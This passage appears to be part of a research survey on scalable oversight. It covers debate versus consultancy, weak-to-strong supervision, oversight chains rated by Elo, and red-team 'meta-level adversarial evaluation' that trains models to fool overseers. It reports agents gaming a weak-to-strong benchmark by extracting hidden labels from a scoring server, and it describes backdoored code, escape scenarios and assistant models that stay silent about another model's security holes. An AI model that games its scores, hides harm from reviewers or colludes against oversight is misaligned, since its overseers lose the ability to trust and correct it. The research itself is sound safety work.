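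Debate could still be the better choice when a missed error would do serious harm. Suppose debate judges are right 70% of the time, whether the model's preferred answer is right or wrong. Consultancy judges are right in 84% of cases when the model's preferred answer is right, but in only 37% when it is wrong. The company with the data centre may accept rejecting more sound code in order to approve fewer security holes. A single average would not show this trade-off, so studies should report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

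Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Their version of this baseline was relatively easy. In the original version, which Roger proposed in 2024, developers also train the consultant to convince the evaluator, so the method under test would have to do better than people deferring to a model with practice at persuading them.

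Zhou and colleagues' study of website specifications shows why the model's own score also matters. The gain from asking the user structured questions depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5, the final documents met 67% of the requirements, compared with 48% for a coding tool that asked the user nothing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62% and 60%, so the user's answers added very little.

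The language model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the user in those comparisons. It worked through 37 cases with the full specification in its prompt, so it could recognise a requirement whenever the system offered one. A real customer may misunderstand the options or not know what they want until they see it. The researchers also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 from requirements they had been given. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but a test with one participant cannot measure how much users differ.

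A study with human overseers therefore needs three comparisons. Comparing the overseers with unaided people shows how much they gain from the method. Comparing them with the model alone, prompted as well as the researchers can manage, shows whether they contribute anything. The third comparison is with deference, which can be plain (people accept every answer) or selective (they overrule the model only on questions whose answers they already know). In the 2022 MMLU study, overseers scored 75%, more than unaided people (57%) and the best-prompted model (66%). But by the earlier formula, selective deference to that model would have scored about 80%.

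Researchers can estimate the score for selective deference without recruiting more participants. They ask each participant for an answer and a confidence rating before showing the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did. Then they replace the participant's low-confidence answers with the model's. They should choose the confidence threshold on a separate set of questions to avoid tuning the baseline to the test. If the oversight method scores higher than this baseline, the overseers have probably gained something from the method beyond what they already knew and what the model would have told them.

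## What sandwiching has shown with weaker models as overseers

Experiments with people are slow. They usually take several weeks to set up, a participant may spend tens of minutes on a single question, and any change to the oversight method means starting again. If a weaker language model plays the overseer, the same trial can take a few hours. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the overseer is, and can repeat a trial with one detail changed. An informal forum proposal called this arrangement artificial sandwiching and recommended using it to try out ideas before testing the promising ones on people.

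Replacing the human overseer with a weak model assumes that the model makes mistakes, and responds to help, in roughly the way a person would. It can also remove the conflict that makes oversight necessary. An AI system's goals may differ from people's, but small and large versions of the same chat model have had much the same training. If they differ only in ability, the small model does best by handing over the task and accepting the answer, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Experimenters therefore have to add a conflict, for example by telling the strong model to argue for a wrong answer.

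Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but consultancy brought no improvement. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance. Pooling several judges' answers by a weighted vote helped people, but no way of combining model judges improved their accuracy significantly.

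The models started at about 85%, so they had much less to learn from a debate than the people did. The researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the topic. They also simulated false beliefs in some of the models, but in most settings debate still didn't help the models to a degree comparable with people. A team that tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned a method that helps people.

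### Training on a weak model's answers

In their experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To find the best possible score, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct answers.

The student might learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model already knows a lot about most tasks, so the teacher only has to convey which task to do. They tested this on 22 standard language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

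On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This result is the most discouraging for oversight, because training from human feedback depends on predicting those preferences.

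Students with much weaker teachers often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. But the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers, which developers would not have for a model that nobody can fully judge.

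Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a future model could be harder than these experiments suggest. First, a model trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little chance to learn the mistakes of small language models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors in the experiments, but that trend might not hold with human teachers. Second, GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing these tasks well. There would be no such examples of abilities beyond any person's, so a future model's knowledge in those areas might be harder to draw out.

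*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines errors that the gap recovered can hide, in which the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is uncertain. These errors are hard to catch because the teacher's prediction is too uncertain to count as evidence against the student's. Of the statistical quantities the paper examines, the variance of the student's predictions was most closely associated with these errors, and the paper suggests using it as an early warning.

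### Debates with a weak judge

Using models as judges lets researchers test debate on many more questions than people could answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models, including Gemini Pro 1.5, each served as judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks when the experimenters randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer.

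Debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better when they read the article themselves. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, as in the mathematics and logic questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than alone. The earlier successes of debate may therefore have come largely from giving the judge facts it lacked.

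In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to using consultancy with randomly assigned answers as the baseline. Half the time, the judge in consultancy hears only the wrong side, so it is not impressive when debate, which always presents both sides, does better. They also object to scoring methods by the judge's accuracy. If a model tells the truth 95% of the time, a judge who believes whatever it says will be 95% accurate without providing any oversight.

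Their alternative measures how much better the model does by telling the truth than by lying. They call it the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two numbers come from separate runs. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and their difference is 0, so the model has no incentive to be honest.

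The human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study provide a rough example. They sided with a truthful consultant in about 84% of sessions and with an untruthful one in about 63%. Treating these shares as probabilities gives a difference of log(0.84) − log(0.63) = 0.29. In debates, the judges sided with the truth 70% of the time and with the false answer 30%, a difference of 0.85 on the same measure. Debate therefore rewarded honesty much more strongly, even though judges believed truthful consultants more often than truthful debaters.

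Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a variant in which 2 is the best possible score and 0 means honesty brings no advantage. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and showing the judge a single argument scored 1.23. When the judge could also question the model making that argument, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so the conversation seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

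The judge answering alone scored 1.24. A model rewarded for agreeing with such a judge has an incentive to be truthful on questions the judge can answer, but the judge learns nothing from the model, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy. The measure is also an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want future work to look at the worst cases too, because approving a single piece of vulnerable code could let a model escape its developers' control.

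### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a stronger baseline, open consultancy, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model (the proposer) solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The debate version added another copy of the strong model as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it believed to be false, and the judge saw the whole problem.

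The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Computers can check both kinds of solution. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identified with how often the judge was correct when it gave that verdict. A judge who approves everything cannot score above 50%, even if nearly every solution is right.

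| Strong model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checks the work: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
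| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, judges with the critic approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than judges without it, and rejected right ones about as often.

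Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did this less often when they had a critic, and the critics were hardly better than the judges at spotting errors. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, we cannot tell from this experiment how much each one matters.

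Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. On code, a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so more computing power alone does not explain the advantage there.

The deference baseline from the human experiments can be applied here as a rule that copies the critic's verdict. That rule would have scored about as well as the judges in the successful pairs, whose macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own. The judges were not necessarily copying, and their checking could protect them against a dishonest critic. But the experiment did not test that protection, because neither the proposer nor the critic was trying to deceive anyone.

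### Debate during training

The strong model stayed fixed in all of these debate experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead used debate to train the strong model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

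In the version without debate, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. During training, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In the earlier notation, the model was increasing the judge's error, E, while the true value of its work, G, fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. If the gap is measured from the judge's own accuracy on the problems, 66.7%,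 the solver closed 56% without the critic and 76% with the critic.

Debate's steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra percentage points. Developers training without debate would have to stop near the accuracy peak, which they could not find without correct answers. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak through many further training steps, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and Janzer's team think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues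 in which training improved the solver's accuracy but also taught the critic, which is meant to protect the judge, to win with spurious objections.

### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can oversee only a slightly stronger one, developers might build a chain. A trusted model would oversee a somewhat stronger model, which would then oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

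chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The researchers had models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, the overseer judges between two opposing arguments. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious fault in a program and the other inspects the program. In Wargames, the two models act out a story in which an AI tries to escape from a company, while a third model narrates and decides what happens.

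Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each game. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot replies. In Debate and Wargames, generally stronger models were better overseers but not better opponents. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, with a larger gain as overseers. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

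Engels and colleagues then used these trends to calculate the success of a chain. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these chances:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

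The 51.7% chance for Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. The figures for the other games are much lower, but a random overseer almost never wins those. The estimated chances generally fell further as the gap widened.

To get these figures, the researchers multiplied the overseer's chances of winning at each step. The whole chain fails if any step fails, so ten steps with a 95% chance each would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Multiplying assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but a dishonest model that passed one inspection might help the next model pass. The calculation also assumes that the trends continue in a straight line for stronger models.

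The chain also relies on a more basic assumption, that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. Finding a backdoor in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it honest, so the chain needs a further procedure, such as retraining, to make a caught model trustworthy. The games don't test any such procedure. The opponents also misbehaved only because their prompts told them to.

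Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, through two intermediate sizes. This recovered more of the gap on chess puzzles than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. The early improvements were small on the language tasks, and there were none on predicting preferences between chatbot replies. The chain helped most where small models had taught slightly larger ones well but much larger ones badly.

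### When the score becomes the target

When an experiment involves no people, an AI agent can run all of it, change the method and try again. Anthropic's automated research project did this with weak-to-strong supervision, where the agents' goal was to increase the gap recovered. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen and colleagues trained the models on two public collections of such preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and included questions from two other collections in the final test.

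The two human researchers reached their score of 0.23 by tuning four existing methods. The nine agents reached 0.97, but they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. The comparison therefore shows that a large automated search can find methods that people missed in a short effort, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person hour for hour.

The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline for code. Another top method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and these were much less accurate for code.

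The trial at production scale used Claude Sonnet 4 and a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had asked it to choose between two replies in a single word, without reasoning first, and its preferences were too weak to correct many wrong labels. They tried only one method on one model, so it is unclear whether the method itself fails on large models.

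Even for the honest methods, the gap recovered measures oversight only indirectly. One method that scored 0.93 found, without using any labels, a pattern of activity inside the strong model that separated true answers from false ones. The weak teacher mainly indicated which end of the pattern meant "true" and which training examples to rely on. This is a legitimate way to use a weak overseer, but it works only if the strong model already represents the right answer in a form that the method can find. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the teacher could judge the student's work.

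The agents' tricks had even less to do with oversight. Besides choosing the most common answer and running code they were supposed to assess, some agents grouped the programming solutions by the language model that wrote them, then worked out which groups contained more errors. That shortcut existed only because of how the researchers built the dataset. When agents extracted hidden labels from the scoring server, they first picked the five test examples they were least sure about, where a correct label would help most.

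Even a few stolen labels can matter. If a test has 1,000 questions and the teacher and the best possible student are 10 percentage points apart, five more correct answers raise the fraction of the gap recovered by 0.05.

Researchers can sort such methods by whether they would still work if nobody had the correct answers. Extracting labels from a scoring server would fail, because there would be no such server. Running the code would often still work, but developers could then rely on the tests and would not need the weak teacher. Researchers can usually assume that a higher score means the student learned more from its teacher when the gap recovered is only a measurement, but once it becomes a target, they first have to inspect how each method got its score.

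The follow-up project on ten known faults in small models used benchmark scores as targets and involved no weak teacher. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to perfect performance, depending on the fault. They also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise their proposals after seeing results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. The study's researchers checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

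## How meta-level adversarial evaluation works

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed meta-level adversarial evaluation in 2023. The example of the model that writes code for its own data centre comes from their proposal. They want the company to find out how harmful the model's code could be and still get the engineer's approval, before the company relies on the engineer's review.

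When the red team finds a harmful policy that the overseer approves, the developers change the oversight method, for example by adding a security specialist to the review, and the red team tries again. In ordinary red teaming, the developers instead change the model, for example by training it to refuse a prompt that made it give dangerous instructions.

The red team trains the model to behave badly, so the result does not depend on whether the model would have misbehaved on its own. For the same reason, Shlegeris and Greenblatt do not try to hide the evaluation from the model. A test that depends on spontaneous misbehavior is much less informative if the model can tell it is being tested.

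### Local adequacy

The evaluation is meant to establish what Shlegeris and Greenblatt call local adequacy. An oversight method is locally adequate for a given model in a given setting if it can identify which of the model's actions there would have harmful consequences, in cases where the model itself knows which ones would.

An engineer might adequately oversee changes to a website but not changes to the software that stores passwords. An overseer can also stop being adequate when the company installs a stronger model, even if the review process stays the same. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would therefore evaluate each use of a model separately. When one reader took the method to rely on similarities between weaker and stronger models, Shlegeris replied that developers should test the actual model they plan to use, in every situation where they deploy it.

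The phrase "in cases where the model knows" makes the standard attainable, because a locally adequate overseer can still approve honest mistakes, including serious ones. Suppose the model uses a widely trusted encryption library with a flaw that nobody has discovered. The engineer approves the change, and attackers later find the flaw. The overseer has missed a harmful action, but the model did not know about the harm either, so the oversight may still be locally adequate. If the model had recognised the flaw and chosen the library because of it, the oversight would have been inadequate.

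Nobody can directly observe everything a model knows, so the evaluation instead measures what the red team can train the model to do. Training against expert scores may teach the model about harms it was unaware of, which will make the overseer look worse than it is against the original model. If the training fails to bring out something the model does know, the overseer will look better than it is.

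### The steps and their conditions

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developers check that the model cannot undermine the evaluation by resisting its own training. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected this to be a concern only with very capable models.
2. They choose proxy failures, which are bad behaviours that they can check and that are about as hard to hide from the overseer as the harm they fear.
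3. For each proxy failure, the red team fine-tunes the model to do as badly as possible according to the ground truth, while keeping its average reward from the overseer close to that of a normally trained policy.
4. The developers use the results to estimate how likely the overseer is to be locally adequate in the setting where they want to use the model.

The last step is easy when the proxy failure differs only slightly from the real one, and harder when the developers could only test a less similar failure.

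Shlegeris and Greenblatt conclude that oversight is locally adequate if the red team cannot produce the proxy failures without looking bad to the overseer, provided that two empirical conditions hold. The proxy failures must be good stand-ins for the failures that matter, and elicitation must work, meaning that the red team can get the model to perform as well as it would if it were trying.

They thought both conditions would hold in many important cases. They had several strategies for constructing proxy failures, and they expected models to become dangerous and useful before becoming able to defeat elicitation in ways nobody could fix. If models gain that ability first, a red team's failure is weak evidence about the overseer.

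### The training objective

In the simplest version, the experimenters have scores from both the overseer and a source of ground truth, such as a panel of experts. The red team starts from the same base model as normal training and uses this reward:

R = α × R_oversight − (1 − α) × R_true

R_oversight is the reward the oversight method gives, and R_true is the reward the experts give. The minus sign means the policy earns more reward when the experts think its work is bad. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the overseer's approval relative to the harm.

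When α is 1, the second term disappears and R equals R_oversight. This is the sandwiching experiment, in which the policy learns only from the overseer and the experts' scores only measure the result. When α is 0, the overseer's judgment has no effect on training. The policy learns to do as badly as possible, and the overseer will probably reject its work.

At the midpoint, α = 0.5, the reward is half of R_oversight − R_true. If both scores use the same scale, this difference is the overseer's error, called E in the first section, so the policy learns to make the overseer overrate its work as much as possible. Normal training can also increase this error, but as a side effect.

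The red team trains a separate policy for each of several values of α and records its average score from the overseer and from the experts. Plotting these pairs of scores gives a curve. With a lower α, the policy is trained to do more harm even if this lowers its score from the overseer. The overseer is missing the harm if the experts' score collapses while the overseer's hardly changes, and noticing it if the two scores fall together.

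The meaning of a given α depends on the scale the experts use. If they marked out of 200 instead of 100, the same α would give their marks twice the influence. Researchers should therefore compare the curves rather than the results at a particular α.

### Finding the worst policy that passes

Shlegeris and Greenblatt use the curve to judge the oversight method. They look at the policies whose average oversight score is in the range that normal training produces and find the one with the worst true score. In real use, developers would have only the oversight score, so they could not reliably rule this policy out.

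Many different policies can pass because many tasks have more than one acceptable solution. *Unexploitable search* describes this problem for work such as coding and research advice. Even a reward that correctly favours honesty, for example, may leave many choices open, and a misaligned model could make them to suit its own ends. The adversarial search looks for the worst policy the reward leaves open.

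Under the proposal's suggested definition of the normal range, the bad policy's average reward must be above the tenth percentile of rewards from normal training, and none of its actions may earn a reward much lower than any seen in normal training. The limit on single actions matters because an average can hide a failure that would raise the alarm. For example, a policy might submit 99 excellent changes and one that the engineer immediately recognises as sabotage. Its average reward would be high, but the company would still investigate.

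Another version of the rule lets the red team's policy earn a lower reward. The defending side, or blue team, runs normal training many times and finds the reward that 99% of the resulting policies exceed. The red team must produce a bad policy that earns more than this reward, without using more training resources than the blue team did.

Suppose the company compares two ways of reviewing code. Under method A, the engineer reads each change and runs the tests. Under method B, the engineer also receives a second model's report on possible security holes. The engineer and a panel of security specialists both give scores from 0 to 100. With either method, 90% of normally trained policies get an average oversight score of at least 85, and 99% get at least 79. The red team obtains these results:

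| α | Method A: oversight score | Method A: true score | Method B: oversight score | Method B: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90 | 80 | 88 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 87 | 35 | 86 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 1 | 30 | 10 |

The sandwiching result in the top row is nearly the same for both methods, but the next row differs clearly between them. At α = 0.8 under method A, the red team's policy earns 0.8 × 87 − 0.2 × 35 = 62.6, while the normal policy would earn 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 80 = 56. Training therefore moves the policy towards the harmful work, and the engineer's score drops by only three points.

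With a cut-off of 85, the worst passing policy has a true score of 35 under method A and 72 under method B. To bring the true score down to 40 under method B, the red team has to accept an oversight score of 70, which would be low enough to be noticed. If the company uses a cut-off of 79 instead, the policy with a true score of 15 also passes under method A, while the result for method B stays the same. Developers should therefore fix the cut-off before they see the curve.

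A hundred changes could have a true score of 72 and still contain several security holes, if each hole lowers the specialists' average by only a point or two.

Training on a weighted sum can also miss the worst policy. Suppose the model could learn a policy that scores 85.5 with the engineer and 31 with the specialists under method A. This policy would pass the cut-off of 85 and do more harm than the policy with a true score of 35. But for any α, either the policy that scores 87 and 35 or the one that scores 80 and 15 earns a higher combined reward, so training would not favor the one in between. A red team can avoid this problem by searching directly for the policy with the lowest true score among those that pass the cut-off. Shlegeris and Greenblatt present the weighted sum as only one of the red team's possible strategies.

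### People or the reward model

The red team could try to fool either the reward model that supplies the scores during training or the procedure that the reward model imitates. Shlegeris and Greenblatt choose the procedure, which is the whole process in which people, probably with AI assistance, look at the model's actions and at information about the results.

They doubt that anyone can make a reward model fully resistant to exploitation, but they do not think it needs to be. Suppose the reward model overrates code with reassuring comments, so the policy learns to write more of them. Engineers review a sample of the new code and give it low marks. The developers add these marks to the reward model's training data, and the comments stop earning extra reward. As long as the developers keep updating the reward model and the policy together, the policy should have little time to exploit any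 one flaw.

This correction fails if the comments also fool the engineers. The engineers' marks would then confirm the reward model's mistake, and collecting more marks would only reinforce it. Meta-level adversarial evaluation therefore tests the engineers and their tools.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which the research nonprofit FAR AI published earlier that year, is less optimistic. It considers plans in which "helper" models train or check a main model. If the helper provides the reward, the main model's training pushes it to exploit the helper's weaknesses. FAR AI rates the risk as high for learned reward models and scalable oversight methods such as debate. People could correct the helper during training, but the main model might find new weaknesses faster than they can respond. It might also learn to trick the people. Scalable oversight is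 supposed to prevent that, but some outputs could deceive both the person and the helper.

FAR AI's main evidence comes from the board game Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The adversary was trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 96% of its games against a superhuman version. An amateur player then learned the winning strategy and beat the program without help. Fixing one weakness did not make KataGo safe. According to FAR AI's essay, an adversary began to win decisively against the original program after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, and against a version patched to stop an earlier attack after 6%.

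The adversary trained against fixed versions of KataGo, so KataGo did not learn from its defeats during these experiments. The results are strong evidence that a fixed helper can fail badly under attack, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt already accept, but weaker evidence about a helper that receives regular corrections.

Greenblatt took up this point in the online discussion of the essay. He argued that if a reward model is easy to exploit, the result is that people have to provide more judgements. The reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy produces, and each batch of new judgements lets training go a little further. Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer judgements. He also thought that a policy that exploited only the reward model would mostly be less useful, so companies would notice the problem early and have commercial reasons to fix it.

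Adam Gleave of FAR AI agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought they might require an impractical number of judgements. The number might grow in proportion to the number of weaknesses if the reward model generalises well, or exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually. For example, if a policy can combine any of 20 tricks, correcting each trick once would take 20 judgements, while correcting each combination once would take about a million.

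Gleave expected the shortage to worsen when developers train a model to do something new. Current training often draws out skills the model already has, which takes relatively little feedback. Teaching it to outperform people would take much longer, and developers might not be able to collect human judgements fast enough. He also worried that if training even briefly rewards a harmful tendency, later corrections might teach the model to hide the tendency instead of removing it.

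He suggested a safeguard in which the developers train a policy against the current reward model and collect people's judgements of the results. They then return the policy to its last saved version and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, moving on only when people approve. The policy they keep has therefore never learned from the mistaken rewards. The additional training time would also measure how much the reward model's weakness slows development.

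Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated correction with small open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In each round, they collected preferences about the latest policy's outputs, retrained the small reward model and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Over four rounds the policies exploited the reward model less but did not stop entirely, and for most versions of the method the improvement slowed after the third round. Keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. When a round started from an already trained policy instead of the original one, the policy often failed to recover from earlier exploitation.

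In these results, correction worked, as Greenblatt expected, but early mistakes sometimes persisted, as Gleave feared. Four widely spaced rounds are also a weak version of the frequent feedback Greenblatt had in mind. Wolf and colleagues could not test what happens when the judges make mistakes, because the large reward model's preferences defined the right answer.

The disagreement is harder to settle for work that people cannot judge at all. Gleave pointed out that nobody can then correct the reward model when it is wrong. As a possible solution, he suggested that a model that imitates human judges might learn to answer "I don't know" when they cannot judge an output, and an oversight method such as debate could then handle those cases. Recognising such outputs would still be difficult, though perhaps easier than making the model resistant to every exploit.

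Shlegeris and Greenblatt's choice of target seems right when people review fresh samples often and can recognise bad work with the help they have. If a company rarely updates its reward model, or uses it to approve work without human review, the reward model is in effect the overseer, so the red team should attack it directly. FAR AI's concern about helper models also applies to any AI assistants the reviewers use, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt include those assistants in the test.

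### Overseers with AI assistants

Using an assistant gives oversight another way to fail, because the assistant may favour the model it is checking. Suppose that in method B the company rewards the second model whenever the engineer confirms a security hole it reported. The first model starts to insert a kind of hole the engineer cannot recognise, and the second model does not report it. The first model keeps the engineer's approval, the second loses no reward, and both appear to work normally.

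A red team could miss this failure if it trained only the first model, against an assistant that honestly reported what it found. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore want to evaluate the whole system. The red team would look for a set of policies, one for each AI, that all earn about as much reward as usual while the overseer fails to penalise a proxy failure.

One model can favour another without any agreement between them, because both can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models that mark other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They also underestimated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves.

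*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar bias towards models that make similar choices, whoever built them. The average correlation between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to the judge was 0.84. The relation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which could explain some of the correlation because accurate models resemble one another. Choosing an assistant from another company may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. Neither study trained a model to exploit its judge's bias, so neither measured how much harm a policy could do that way, as the adversarial evaluation is designed to do.

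Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried to define the test mathematically for the case of several AIs. They describe the oversight method as a game in which each AI has its own reward. A set of policies is in equilibrium if no AI could earn more by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The blue team runs the training repeatedly to find how close to equilibrium the policies almost always get. The red team then has to find a harmful set of policies that is equally close.

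This definition has several problems. The AIs may be copies of one model, so a change to one can change the others. It is then unclear what it means for one AI to change its policy alone. Even if the others stay fixed, further training will often teach an AI to exploit their weaknesses. A set of policies that works well in practice may therefore be far from equilibrium, and the definition would exclude it. The theory also has to account for limited computing power, because no real training run can find every possible improvement.

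Every formal version that Shlegeris and Greenblatt devised had a counterexample, although they had spent only a few days on the problem and thought the counterexamples somewhat unrealistic. They suggested that people could use common sense to judge whether a red team had found a set of policies that looked good to the overseer but did harm. That may be enough for research, but when a company wants to release a model, someone without a stake in the release should make that judgment instead of the company's own staff.

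In a later comment on the proposal, Shlegeris regretted that nobody had really developed its arguments further and that there was still little empirical research. He now regarded it as part of AI control, the study of safety measures that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. A few experiments have since used similar designs, including *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, which trains models in a word game with different strengths of adversarial incentive. In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) describe their study of AI-written research proposals as the kind of evaluation Shlegeris and Greenblatt had in mind.

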